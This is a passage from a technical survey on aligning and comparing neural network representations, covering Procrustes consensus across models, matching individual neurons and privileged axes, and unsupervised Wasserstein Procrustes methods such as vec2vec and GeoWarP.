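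This result follows mathematically because Achara and colleagues ran k-means separately on each model, and k-means uses only distances, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating a model's points therefore could not change which groupings fit best. In another experiment, they measured how far apart the classes lay relative to the spread within each class, and this figure was also the same before and after GPA (0.452).

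The unchanged ARI is therefore not evidence against the alignment, since it would have been 0.198 whether the ten models agreed perfectly or had nothing in common. A test of the alignment has to use distances between models, for instance by clustering the consensus or pooling the points of all ten. Achara and colleagues raised the ARI to 0.300 by adding a correction that is not a rotation.

### Five language models in one space

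The image models in these experiments often had similar training. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, used a more varied set of five small language models. Four were transformers from different organisations. The fifth was Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back at individual words.

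Gabriel and colleagues wrote 400 short probe inputs, in two sets of 200, covering facts, questions, nonsense sentences, code and six other kinds of text. They represented each probe in each model by averaging the model's final-layer activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words). The main test left out code and foreign-language text, because their representations lie far from all the others in every model, which makes agreement look better than it is. Of the 160 probes left in each set, they used 128 to fit PCA with 100 dimensions and the five rotations, and the other 32 to test retrieval. Retrieval succeeded if the vector from another model nearest to one model's vector for a probe was the one for the same probe. Guessing would succeed 1 time in 32, or 0.031. They repeated this until every probe had been held out once.

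| Held-out retrieval, final layer | First probe set | Second probe set |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| Separate linear map for each ordered pair | 0.816 | 0.854 |
| Chance | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Every pair did well, including those with Mamba; the lowest of the 20 accuracies on either set was 0.77. This is good evidence that the final layers arrange ordinary prose in similar ways. It is weaker evidence for the consensus itself, because the linear maps were a poor baseline. A linear map between two models with 2,048 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, which Gabriel and colleagues estimated from 128 probes, while a rotation in 100 dimensions has only 4,950. A separate rotation for each pair would be a fairer baseline. Achara and colleagues made that comparison on translated sentences in ten languages, and GPA retrieved 43.3% correctly, compared with 43.0% for pairwise rotations.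 When the data are clean, the main reasons to use a consensus are consistency and economy.

The constraint did not always help. In the middle layers, GPA scored 0.26–0.40, compared with 0.56–0.67 for the linear maps, even though those maps had just as little data. These layers evidently share information that a rotation of the leading 100 dimensions can't align.

The choice of landmarks also limits where the map works. With 10 candidates per test, a space fitted on prose reached an accuracy of 0.90 for commands and for lists, which it had not been fitted on, but only 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Text dense with symbols scored 0.24, while prose full of numbers scored 0.81, so numbers were not the main obstacle. Adding examples of code and foreign-language text to the fit raised held-out accuracy on them from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on the original categories by only 0.02. There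 were few items of each kind, and Gabriel and colleagues wrote all of them, so it is uncertain exactly where the map stops working.

### Agreement on a single input

A consensus also shows which inputs the networks represent similarly. Once the activations share axes, each input has one point per network, and the more tightly those points cluster, the more similar the networks' representations of that input are.

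In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla used this to compare 21 image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers. "Barycentre" is another name for the consensus. They padded the activations with zeros, fitted the rotations on one set of images and tested them on 5,000 others. For every model, the nearest point in another model belonged to the same image at least 64% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. But the models' values along the aligned axes had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. Matching images is a more lenient test, because the right image only has to be closer than the other 4,999.

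Saha and colleagues scored each image by the average cosine similarity between its aligned vectors. Typical, uncluttered images scored higher than ambiguous or crowded ones. The ranking was much the same for convolutional networks and transformers but largely disappeared in untrained networks, so it reflects something learned. For language models, more predictable sentences tended to get more agreement, though the relationship was weak (a partial correlation of 0.19).

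They also aligned image models with language models trained without images, using 800 captioned photographs as landmarks. Given a caption, the shared space ranked the right photograph first among 200 in 54.0% of cases. CLIP, which was trained on a very large number of captioned images, did so in 52.5%. CLIP did better in the other direction, ranking the right caption for a photograph first in 58.0% of cases, compared with 41.5% for the shared space.

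Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, aligned four large vision transformers, each trained differently, on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They measured agreement on each image by its GPA residual, the distance from a network's rotated point to the consensus point. They then compared the vision models with language models given only the captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model about which items are close neighbours was up to twice as high for images with small residuals as for those with large ones.

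Hosseini and colleagues fitted rotations in 1,536 dimensions to only 1,024 images and computed the residuals on those same images, so some of the agreement may be fitted noise of the kind Yin and Ling warned about. As a partial check, they left out one vision model at a time and used the residuals of the other three to predict how far it would lie from their consensus on each image. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43. Some images therefore tend to have larger residuals across models, but much of the variation is particular to each model.

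### Why a good fit names no neurons

Even if the residual is zero, meaning the two spaces have the same shape, we still don't know which neurons correspond. In the earlier example with the cat, the dog and the car, GPA fits the original table to the rotated one perfectly, but its map sends the dog neuron to −0.8 times the first neuron plus 0.6 times the second. This mixture correctly solves the Procrustes problem, but it doesn't match the dog neuron to any single neuron.

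In a real layer the mixtures are much larger. Each consensus axis is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a network, with squared weights that add up to 1, and nothing in the GPA objective favours putting most of the weight on one neuron. The axes are also arbitrary, because multiplying every Qᵢ and G by the same orthogonal matrix R leaves all the distances, and hence the residual, unchanged. Gabriel and colleagues started their loop from the first model's activations, while Saha and colleagues started from the average of all the models. Even on identical data, those two choices could give consensus spaces with the same shape but different axes. So the inputs that score highest on axis 12, for example, don't show that the networks share a feature there.

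For the same reason, GPA can't settle whether neurons correspond. Khosla and Williams distinguish the hypothesis that networks converge on similar tuning curves from the hypothesis that they converge on the same space with arbitrarily rotated axes. Both predict an equally good Procrustes fit, but they make very different claims about neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that if a layer's activations can be rotated freely, an individual neuron carries no significant information.

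A bad fit is also ambiguous, because two codes can carry the same information without being related by a rotation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions further away, and not at all beyond 90°. If the preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the stimuli at 0° and 90° each activate a different single neuron, so the inner product of their responses is 0. If all the preferred directions shift by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons, and the two stimuli have one of these in common, so the inner product is ½. Rotations preserve inner products, so no rotation maps one code onto the other, although a linear readout recovers the direction perfectly from either.

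Much the same is true of features as of neurons. If a researcher has already found a direction d in network a that detects French text, dQ_aQ_bᵀ is a reasonable guess at the corresponding direction in network b, and researchers transfer probes this way. But the researcher has to supply d. The rotation maps every direction equally well, whether or not that direction represents a feature, and it doesn't identify which latent in network b, if any, is the counterpart.

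## Matching individual neurons by their responses

To match individual neurons, we read the activation matrix by columns, so each neuron is a point and each shared input is an axis. Rotating this space would spoil the comparison by mixing the response to the cat with the response to the dog. We therefore don't estimate a rotation, and the only unknown is which neurons match.

### Reordering axes and pairing tuning curves

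We could also keep the row reading, where the points are labelled inputs, and find the order of the neuron axes that brings each input's point in network a closest to its point in network b. This is a Procrustes problem with permutations instead of rotations, sometimes called permutation Procrustes. Khosla and Williams prove that it has the same solution as pairing unlabelled tuning curves.

Let uᵢ be the tuning curve of neuron i in network a and vⱼ that of neuron j in network b, with N neurons in each. If the permutation P moves neuron i to position σ(i), then

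||Y_aP − Y_b||² = ||u₁ − v_σ(1)||² + … + ||u_N − v_σ(N)||².

The left side sums the squared entries in a table of differences. Summing by row gives the squared distances between matching inputs, and summing by column gives the squared distances between paired tuning curves. The total is the same either way, so the same permutation minimises both. A general rotation does not pair individual tuning curves like this, because each new column mixes all the old ones.

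The earlier table of a cat, a dog and a car, and its copy rotated by about 53°, give these squared distances between tuning curves:

| | Rotated neuron 1: (3, 2, 6) | Rotated neuron 2: (4, 11, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron 1: (5, 10, 10) | 84 | 6 |
| Original neuron 2: (0, 5, 0) | 54 | 116 |

Pairing each neuron with the one that has the other number gives a squared residual of 6 + 54 = 60, and pairing neurons with the same number gives 200. The best permutation therefore leaves a squared residual of 60, whereas a rotation leaves none.

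The best matching depends on how we prepare the data. If we first subtract each neuron's average response, it reverses: pairing neurons with the same number gives a total distance of 26.7, compared with 46.7 for the alternative. Original neuron 1 was closer to rotated neuron 2 in the raw data partly because both are highly active on average. Many studies instead use correlations, which ignore each neuron's average and scale. The best matching in this example has correlations of 0.28 and 0.82, an average of 0.55.

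### Finding the best matching

Matching neurons one-to-one between two layers is a linear assignment problem, because the score for pairing two neurons doesn't depend on how the others are paired. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in polynomial time, without trying every matching. For layers of 1,000 neurons, there are 1,000! possible matchings, a number with 2,568 digits.

Khosla and Williams explain why by considering fractional matchings, in which a neuron may be divided among several partners. Such a matching is a table of non-negative shares whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Finding the table with the smallest total mismatch is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every such table is a weighted average of permutation matrices, and its total mismatch is the same weighted average of theirs. An average can't be lower than its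 smallest member, so some permutation has a total mismatch at least as low as that of any fractional matching.

### The filter left without a partner

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared two ways of matching units across their four image classifiers. They recorded every unit's activations over the ImageNet validation set and computed the correlation rᵢⱼ between each unit i in one network and each unit j in the same layer of another. In the convolutional layers, a unit was a filter applied at every position in the image.

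One-to-one matching uses each unit exactly once and maximises the average correlation:

s_one = (1/N) max_σ (r₁σ(1) + … + r_Nσ(N)).

Semi-matching gives each unit in network a its best partner in network b, even if another unit has already taken that partner:

s_semi = (1/N_a) Σᵢ maxⱼ rᵢⱼ.

The semi-matching score is never lower, because it maximises the same correlations under fewer constraints.

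In the first convolutional layer, the two methods gave most filters the same partner, especially those with high correlations. But the semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some filters had no close counterpart. Average correlations were highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lowest in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, kept seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer.

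Where the two methods disagreed, one-to-one matching often gave much worse pairs. Li and colleagues proposed that this happens in cases like the earlier example, where six face filters have only five counterparts. Semi-matching would let the sixth filter share a counterpart, but reusing counterparts causes a different problem.

### Sharing partners fairly

Khosla and Williams illustrate this problem with three small networks. Networks 1 and 2 have three neurons each, and no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. Network 3 has six neurons, which reproduce the tuning curves of both smaller networks. Semi-matching from either smaller network to network 3 gives a perfect score of 1, but networks 1 and 2 score 0 with each other. Two networks can therefore each match a third perfectly without being alike.

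The score is also asymmetric. Matching from network 3 to network 1 gives a score of 0.5, because only half of network 3's neurons have a counterpart in network 1. More generally, matching into a wide layer tends to give a high score, because each neuron in the other network has more possible matches. Requiring each neuron in the wide layer to be used at most once doesn't help here, because network 3 has a separate match for every neuron in network 1.

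Soft matching requires both networks to use all their neurons. Each neuron in network a has a share of 1/N_a to distribute, and each neuron in network b must receive a share of 1/N_b. The transport plan T records how much of neuron i goes to neuron j, and the score is

s_soft = max_T Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼrᵢⱼ.

In the example, each neuron in network 1 has a share of 1/3, and each neuron in network 3 can receive only 1/6. Half of each share goes to an identical neuron and the other half must go to an unrelated one, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 in both directions.

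The corresponding soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible value of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ||uᵢ − vⱼ||². It is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. It obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Computing the best plan takes about N³ log N steps for two layers of N neurons.

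Soft matching can compare layers of different widths. When the widths are equal, however, the argument about fractional matchings shows that it has a one-to-one solution, so the sixth face filter must still be paired with a neuron in the other layer. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) avoids such spurious pairs by allowing neurons to remain unmatched.

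### Comparing with rotated axes

Any matching method will find some correlation because it picks the best matches from many candidates. To test whether individual neurons matter, Khosla and Williams rotate one network's activations at random and match the neurons again. The rotation does not change the quality of a Procrustes fit, and it should not change the matching score much if the original axes were arbitrary. If the score falls, the networks share something about their individual axes, which researchers then call privileged.

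Khosla and Williams applied this test to early and late convolutional layers of image classifiers, gradually rotating the axes from their original position to a random one. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, both for networks that differed only in their seed and for networks with different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

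*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) reports results for four larger architectures trained on ImageNet. It compares two seeds of each architecture at every convolutional layer, using each filter's activation at the centre of the image. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring layer to the highest.

| Architecture | One-to-one score, original axes | One-to-one score, rotated axes | Advantage of original axes, by layer |
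|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the percentages as drops in the score, but a score can't drop by more than 100% and stay positive, so the percentages must be relative to the rotated score. The advantage is large in many layers, but one layer of ResNet50 still scored 0.74 after a random rotation, so even a high score may be weak evidence about individual neurons. A likely reason for the high rotated score is that almost any two axes correlate when a layer's activations vary mainly along a few directions.

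Scores were generally highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Orthogonal maps aligned the networks much better than permutations did, and nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so the networks' feature spaces were more similar as wholes than neuron by neuron.

### Language models

The effect is weaker in language models. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. They used 100 million tokens and a rotated layer as the baseline, a comparison Nandan and colleagues later adopted. In one GPT2-medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded the rotated baseline by more than 0.5 on average across four other seeds. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small, and it is unclear why the two differ.

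These few neurons were also unusual in that they were mostly inactive but occasionally responded strongly, as one would expect of neurons that detect a single feature. Most had a clear interpretation. For example, one responded almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them.

The residual stream is a harder test because the architecture doesn't single out any axes there. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared one small language model with 12 others, using 627 sentences. They paired axes by semi-matching on some sentences and measured the correlations on others, so that chance matches would not inflate the score. They also counted strong negative correlations as matches.

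The average score was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the original axes scored higher for all 12 pairs. A copy of the same model trained from another seed scored higher, at 0.30, but the rotation lowered its score by a similar amount, so the higher score came mostly from a more similar space overall rather than from more similar axes.

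De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest matching score. This rotation scored far higher than the original axes in every model, so most of what the models share lies along directions that combine several neurons. They contrast this with vision networks, whose original axes score much closer to the best rotation. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across vision networks with different architectures and training objectives, and across the brains of different people.

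### Why axes might recur

One explanation is that the nonlinear function breaks the symmetry between axes. Suppose two neurons in network a receive inputs z₁ and z₂, and the corresponding neurons in network b receive the rotated inputs (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Both networks apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output of the first neuron in network b bends along the line z₁ + z₂ = 0. The outputs in network a bend only where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, and no weighted sum of them bends along any other line. So no linear map relates the two layers after ReLU, even though a rotation related them before it.

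Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if linear maps relate two networks exactly at two successive layers, every neuron that the task uses must have its own counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. For ReLU, a neuron counts as used if its input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and the next layer uses its output. The theorem guarantees matches for a share m/N of the neurons, where m is the smallest number of used neurons with which that architecture can solve the task and N is the number of neurons in the layer. If a task needs 200 used neurons and the layer has 1,000, the guaranteed share is only 20%.

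Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes. They also prove approximate versions of their theorem, since real networks are almost never related exactly. Gurnee and colleagues' figures suggest that large language models are some way from the ideal case, either because the linear relation is too loose or because the layers have more neurons than they need. The theorem doesn't explain the small effect in the residual stream, which has no nonlinear function on each axis. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this effect may come from Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes as special.

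The timing of convergence is harder to reconcile with the idea that the task causes it. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the alignment between image classifiers appeared within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute it mainly to the shared images and architecture. However, this finding concerns the alignment scores, not their advantage over rotated axes. De Varda and colleagues tracked that advantage in language models, where it grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, with the largest increase late in training.

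Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether shared axes are useful. They trained 180 image classifiers while rewarding either high or low soft matching with a reference network. The networks trained for high alignment classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately, whichever layer was aligned, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes work better than others, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. A network can also lower its soft matching score by changing the distances between inputs, and that alone might make it less accurate.

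### From a score to a list of pairs

A high matching score is evidence of shared axes only if it clearly exceeds the score after a random rotation, preferably on inputs that weren't used to choose the pairs. The score is also an average, so 0.5 could mean that half the neurons have perfect counterparts and the rest have none, or that every neuron has a mediocre partner. Only the first case gives reliable pairs, so the correlations of individual pairs matter more than their average.

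A high semi-matching score doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence, because many neurons may share the same partner. Running the semi-matching in both directions and keeping only mutual best matches ensures that no partner is shared, but leaves some neurons unmatched. One-to-one matching returns a complete list of pairs even when some neurons have no counterpart.

A low matching score doesn't mean that two networks represent different things. In the example with the cat, the dog and the car, the average correlation was only 0.55 even though one table was an exact rotation of the other. A Procrustes fit is therefore worth computing as well. If that fit is good but the matching is poor, the two representations are approximately the same up to a rotation, but their individual neurons don't correspond.

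## Estimating the rotation and the matching together

So far the shared inputs have supplied either the matched points or the common axes. Without them, as with the decoder directions of two SAEs, both the matching and the rotation are unknown. Let X and Y be two such tables of vectors, with n rows each. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, look for a permutation P and an orthogonal matrix Q together, by minimising

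||PXQ − Y||².

The name comes from the Wasserstein distance. For a fixed Q, the smallest value over all permutations is the squared Wasserstein distance between the rotated rows of X and the rows of Y.

### Two easy steps that can get stuck

Each unknown is easy to find once we know the other. Given P, the rows of PX and Y are matched, and Schönemann's formula gives the best Q. Given Q, the rows of XQ and Y are points in the same coordinate system, so we can compute the mismatch of every possible pair and find the best P by linear assignment. The standard exact method, the Hungarian algorithm, takes about n³ steps. We can therefore guess either P or Q and alternate between the two steps. Neither step can raise the residual, so the procedure converges.

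The procedure often settles on a wrong answer because the orthogonal map is fitted to the current pairing, so the next assignment step tends to return the same pairing. In the earlier example of three points and a copy turned by 90°, suppose the starting pairing matches point 1 with point 3, point 3 with point 1, and point 2 with itself. The best orthogonal map for this pairing is a reflection with a squared residual of 0.30. After the reflection, every point of X is closest to the point it is already paired with. The assignment step therefore changes nothing and the procedure stops, although the correct pairing has a residual of 0. All six pairings in this example are stopping points, including the worst, which has a residual of 5.58.

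The joint problem is hard because it is not convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two candidate solutions is also a candidate, and its error is at most the same weighted average of their errors, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A mixture of two rotations, however, is generally not a rotation. For example, the average of no rotation and a half turn in the plane is the zero matrix, which sends every point to the origin. The best matching P and the best rotation Q also depend on each other, so changing both at once may help when changing either alone does not.

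The result depends on a good starting point, and we cannot avoid guessing one by matching each row equally to every row of Y. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* that each row's partner would then be the average of Y, which is zero after centring, so the Procrustes step would have nothing to fit.

### Comparing distances inside each set

One way to find a starting point is to leave out the rotation. The distances between the rows of X stay the same however the space is turned, so we can compare them directly with the distances between the rows of Y. Gromov-Wasserstein matching finds the transport plan T that minimises

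Σ TᵢⱼTₖₗ (d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ))²,

summed over all i, j, k and l. A term is large if the plan matches i to j and k to l, but i and k are much closer together than j and l. The two sets may have different numbers of points and even different dimensions. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) applied this to words in different languages, using how words relate to one another within each language instead of their positions.

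In the three-point example, both triangles have sides of about 2.24, 2.83 and 4.12. The correct pairing matches equal sides, so its cost is 0. Swapping points 1 and 3 matches the 2.24 side of each triangle with the 2.83 side of the other, which gives a cost of 0.70 if we count each pair of points once. We can therefore reject the wrong pairing without computing a rotation.

This makes the matching problem harder, because how well two items match now depends on the other pairs. For one-to-one matchings, this is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general. Good approximate methods exist, but they can also get stuck in local optima when there are many points.

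Grave and colleagues show how closely the two formulations are related. For a given P, the residual after the best rotation depends only on the sum of the singular values of (PX)ᵀY. If we use the sum of their squares instead, the task is to maximise

tr(PK_XPᵀK_Y), with K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ.

The problem no longer involves Q. K_X and K_Y hold the inner products within each set (for feature directions, the matrix K from earlier), and the task is to reorder the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way so that it matches the other as closely as possible. This is Gromov-Wasserstein matching with inner products in place of distances.

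Grave and colleagues then made the problem convex by allowing fractional matchings and minimising a related mismatch between the two tables. They used the solution only as a starting point for the alternation, which they ran on small random batches. To test it, they trained pairs of word embeddings, in which a model learns one vector for each word, and tried to match 10,000 English words between the two models. They scored the less frequent half of the words:

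| What differed between the two models | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, convex start |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Training text | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Size of the context window | 0.39 | 0.987 |
| Training algorithm | 0.59 | 0.985 |

The starting point made the difference, since the alternation afterwards was the same. But the convex problem needs suitable data. In the test with different training texts, its solution gave an accuracy of 0.97 when Grave and colleagues used the first 2,000 words of each list, and 0.23 when they used 2,000 random words. This is probably because two random draws of 2,000 words from 10,000 share only about 400 words, so most words had no counterpart.

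### From words to whole texts

The joint problem is older than its use on neural networks. Schnaus and colleagues trace Wasserstein Procrustes to *The Softassign Procrustes Matching Algorithm*, which Rangarajan, Chui and Bookstein presented at a medical imaging conference in 1997. Interest grew about twenty years later with unsupervised word translation, which aims to infer a bilingual dictionary from word embeddings trained separately on each language.

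Some researchers trained a map from one language to the other alongside a second network, which was trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones. Hoshen and Wolf instead alternated between nearest-neighbour matching and Procrustes, restarting 500 times to find a good solution. Grave and colleagues got comparable results from a single run. After a final refinement, their method translated 82.8% of English test words correctly into Spanish, compared with 82.7% for a Procrustes fit that started from a known dictionary. For English to Russian, the figures were 43.7% and 51.3%, so known pairs still helped when the languages were less alike.

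Text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector, are a harder case. Two collections of passages may have no passage in common, whereas two vocabularies mostly contain words for the same things. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec for this case. It trains small neural networks to translate vectors between two encoders, using a million passages for each encoder and no passage for both. The training objective has three main parts:

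- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

For 20 ordered pairs of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases.

Six of those 20 results are weak evidence that vec2vec can translate between spaces, because the encoders in those pairs were built on the same pretrained model, BERT, and their spaces were already compatible. Untranslated vectors gave the right text in 99–100% of cases. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors gave almost no correct matches, so vec2vec's correct matches there came from its translation. Gromov-Wasserstein matching on individual texts also gave almost no correct matches for these pairs, even though Jha and colleagues gave it the same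 texts in both spaces.

Training vec2vec was unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several starts. When Schnaus and colleagues ran it on ten pairs of encoders and averaged over seeds, the average was at or near chance for five of them. A user with no known pairs can't measure accuracy to choose among runs. They can compute the residual, but the three-point example shows that a wrong matching can have a residual almost as low as the right one.

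Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced vec2vec's neural networks with a roughly orthogonal linear map and matched clusters before matching texts. This method found the right text in 96–100% of cases for all 20 pairs of encoders. It used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec had needed one to seven days on a GPU. For one pair of encoders, the method often reached a poorer solution until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even with the poorer solutions, it found about 90% of the right texts, but a user without known matches could not have directly detected the problem.

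### GeoWarP, step by step

Schnaus and colleagues built on this method to align different kinds of models, such as image and language models. Their procedure, GeoWarP, uses clusters to find a starting point, then improves it with Wasserstein Procrustes. X and Y are now the vectors for two unpaired collections, for instance images and captions of other images.

1. Centre both collections and scale every vector to length 1.
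2. Draw 10,000 vectors at random from each collection, and divide each sample into 30 clusters with k-means. Let A and B hold the cluster centres, one per row.
3. Find the permutation P that makes the inner products within A most similar to those within PB. The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of inner products after centring and ignores their overall scale.
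4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new samples, 30 times in all, and average the matrices AᵀPB (divided by the number of clusters) to get M.
5. Score every image x against every caption y by xMyᵀ. Match images to captions one-to-one by linear assignment, in blocks of 10,000, and fit a rotation to these provisional pairs.
6. Draw new batches and alternate between assignment and Procrustes 100 times.

Matching 30 clusters is a quadratic assignment problem small enough to solve well in seconds. Cluster centres are also more stable than individual points. Two samples of photographs will probably both contain a group of street scenes and a group of meals, even if no photograph appears in both. The clusters and their numbering differ between repetitions, but the results can still be averaged because the rows and columns of M correspond to the axes of the two models. Averaging limits the influence of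 a wrong match in any one repetition.

The provisional pairs in step 5 need not be correct either. If the images and captions come from different photographs, no image has a true partner, and the assignment can at best pair a photograph of a beach with a caption about another beach. Thousands of such pairs can still determine a useful rotation because their errors partly cancel.

If the two spaces have different dimensions, Q is a rectangular matrix with perpendicular rows or columns of length 1. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

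Schnaus and colleagues compared different starting methods by measuring the fraction of wrong candidates that lie closer than the true match. This score is 0 for a perfect alignment and 0.5 for a random one. These are the scores before the final alternation:

| Starting method | Two text encoders | An image model and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Match the leading principal components | 0.503 | 0.265 |
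| Gromov-Wasserstein on individual points, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on individual points, uniform start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
| Match 30 clusters with mini-vec2vec's solver | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| Match 30 clusters with GeoWarP's solver | 0.000 | 0.076 |

The alternation then improved the last score from 0.076 to 0.020. The two text encoders were already aligned before it began. So the alternation, which gives Wasserstein Procrustes its name, contributed less to the alignment than the cluster matching did, at least in these two cases.

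### How well GeoWarP works

In their main test, Schnaus and colleagues used seven image models and three language models, none trained jointly with a model of the other kind. They gave each image model the photographs from half of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and each language model the captions from the other half. They then measured the alignment on 40,504 other photographs with known captions.

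| Method | Average fraction of wrong candidates closer than the true match |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.5 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 |
| GeoWarP | 0.154 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs | 0.0006 |

GeoWarP did better than mini-vec2vec on 17 of the 21 model pairs. But a score of 0.154 means about 6,200 of the 40,504 candidates were closer than the correct one, compared with about 24 for CLIP. The alignment captures the general subject of a photograph far better than its details.

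That is enough for rough classification. When Schnaus and colleagues mapped CIFAR-10 images into the language space and chose the nearest of ten class descriptions, they classified 47.4% correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The method also didn't depend on hidden pairs in the two halves of one collection. With MS COCO photographs and captions from a different collection, the average score was 0.236, worse than before but still well below chance.

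Even a few known pairs can supplement the geometry, so they are worth using when available. Schnaus and colleagues added them to both the cluster matching and the Procrustes steps for one image model and one language model. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's score was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to equal what GeoWarP achieved with none.

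Results were much better when both models handled the same kind of data. For ten pairs of text encoders, the average score rounded to 0.0000. The text-encoder test is closer to comparing two language models than the image-caption test is.

Success depended on how similar the two spaces already were. Across 14 pairs of data types from several sciences, CKA accounted for 69% of the variance in the scores. Six pairs, including galaxy images with galaxy spectra, scored close to chance, and none had a CKA above 0.25. High similarity did not guarantee success, though. Two kinds of measurement on the same blood cells had a CKA of 0.96, but their score averaged only 0.22 and varied a lot between runs. In another experiment on single cells, four cell lines formed clearly separate groups in both spaces, but GeoWarP matched two of them to each other. Even when the geometry determines a unique answer,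 the algorithm may not find a good one.

CKA is also of limited practical use as a predictor, because Schnaus and colleagues computed it on matched samples, which users of an unpaired method don't have. They note that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

### From texts and images to features

In the GeoWarP, vec2vec and mini-vec2vec experiments, each point is the vector of a whole image, text or other sample. None of the papers discussed here reports a test on neurons or on the decoder directions of different models, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often features are matched correctly.

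Features are probably harder to match than images and captions. A researcher can collect more texts to make the cluster centres more stable, but a dictionary has a fixed number of latents. Approximate partners are also less useful for features. Matching a photo of a beach to a caption about another beach still helps to estimate the rotation, but matching a latent for French text to one for Spanish text is an error if the aim is to transfer labels. Dividing the data into batches is also a problem, because a latent's only true partner may be in a different batch. GeoWarP can tolerate this with images because almost any large batch of captions contains something similar.

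Word embeddings are a better analogy for dictionaries because both are limited lists of learned vectors, most of which have one counterpart in the other model. Grave and colleagues matched English embeddings almost perfectly, which shows that the joint problem can be solved for thousands of such vectors. But those models had the same vocabulary, and the poor result with random subsets of words suggests that matching may work poorly when many latents have no counterpart.

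Features could be matched indirectly, because a rotation between two activation spaces applies to directions as well as to points. A researcher who has activations from both models, but on different texts, could estimate Q from those activations alone, rotate one dictionary to D_aQ, and match its rows to D_b by linear assignment, comparing each latent with the whole of the other dictionary. The success with text encoders makes this plausible, though layers inside a language model may be less similar than the final outputs of encoders trained to represent meaning. If the researcher can run both models, it is easier to give them the same texts and avoid the unlabelled problem.

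If two networks have seen different inputs, the coordinates of their neurons' tuning curves don't correspond, so there is no rotation to estimate. One could still compute the correlations between neurons within each network and use Gromov-Wasserstein matching to compare the two tables of correlations. This would require the two sets of inputs to be similar in kind, because the correlation between a cat neuron and a dog neuron, for example, depends on how often cats and dogs appear together.

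### A consensus of several unlabelled sets

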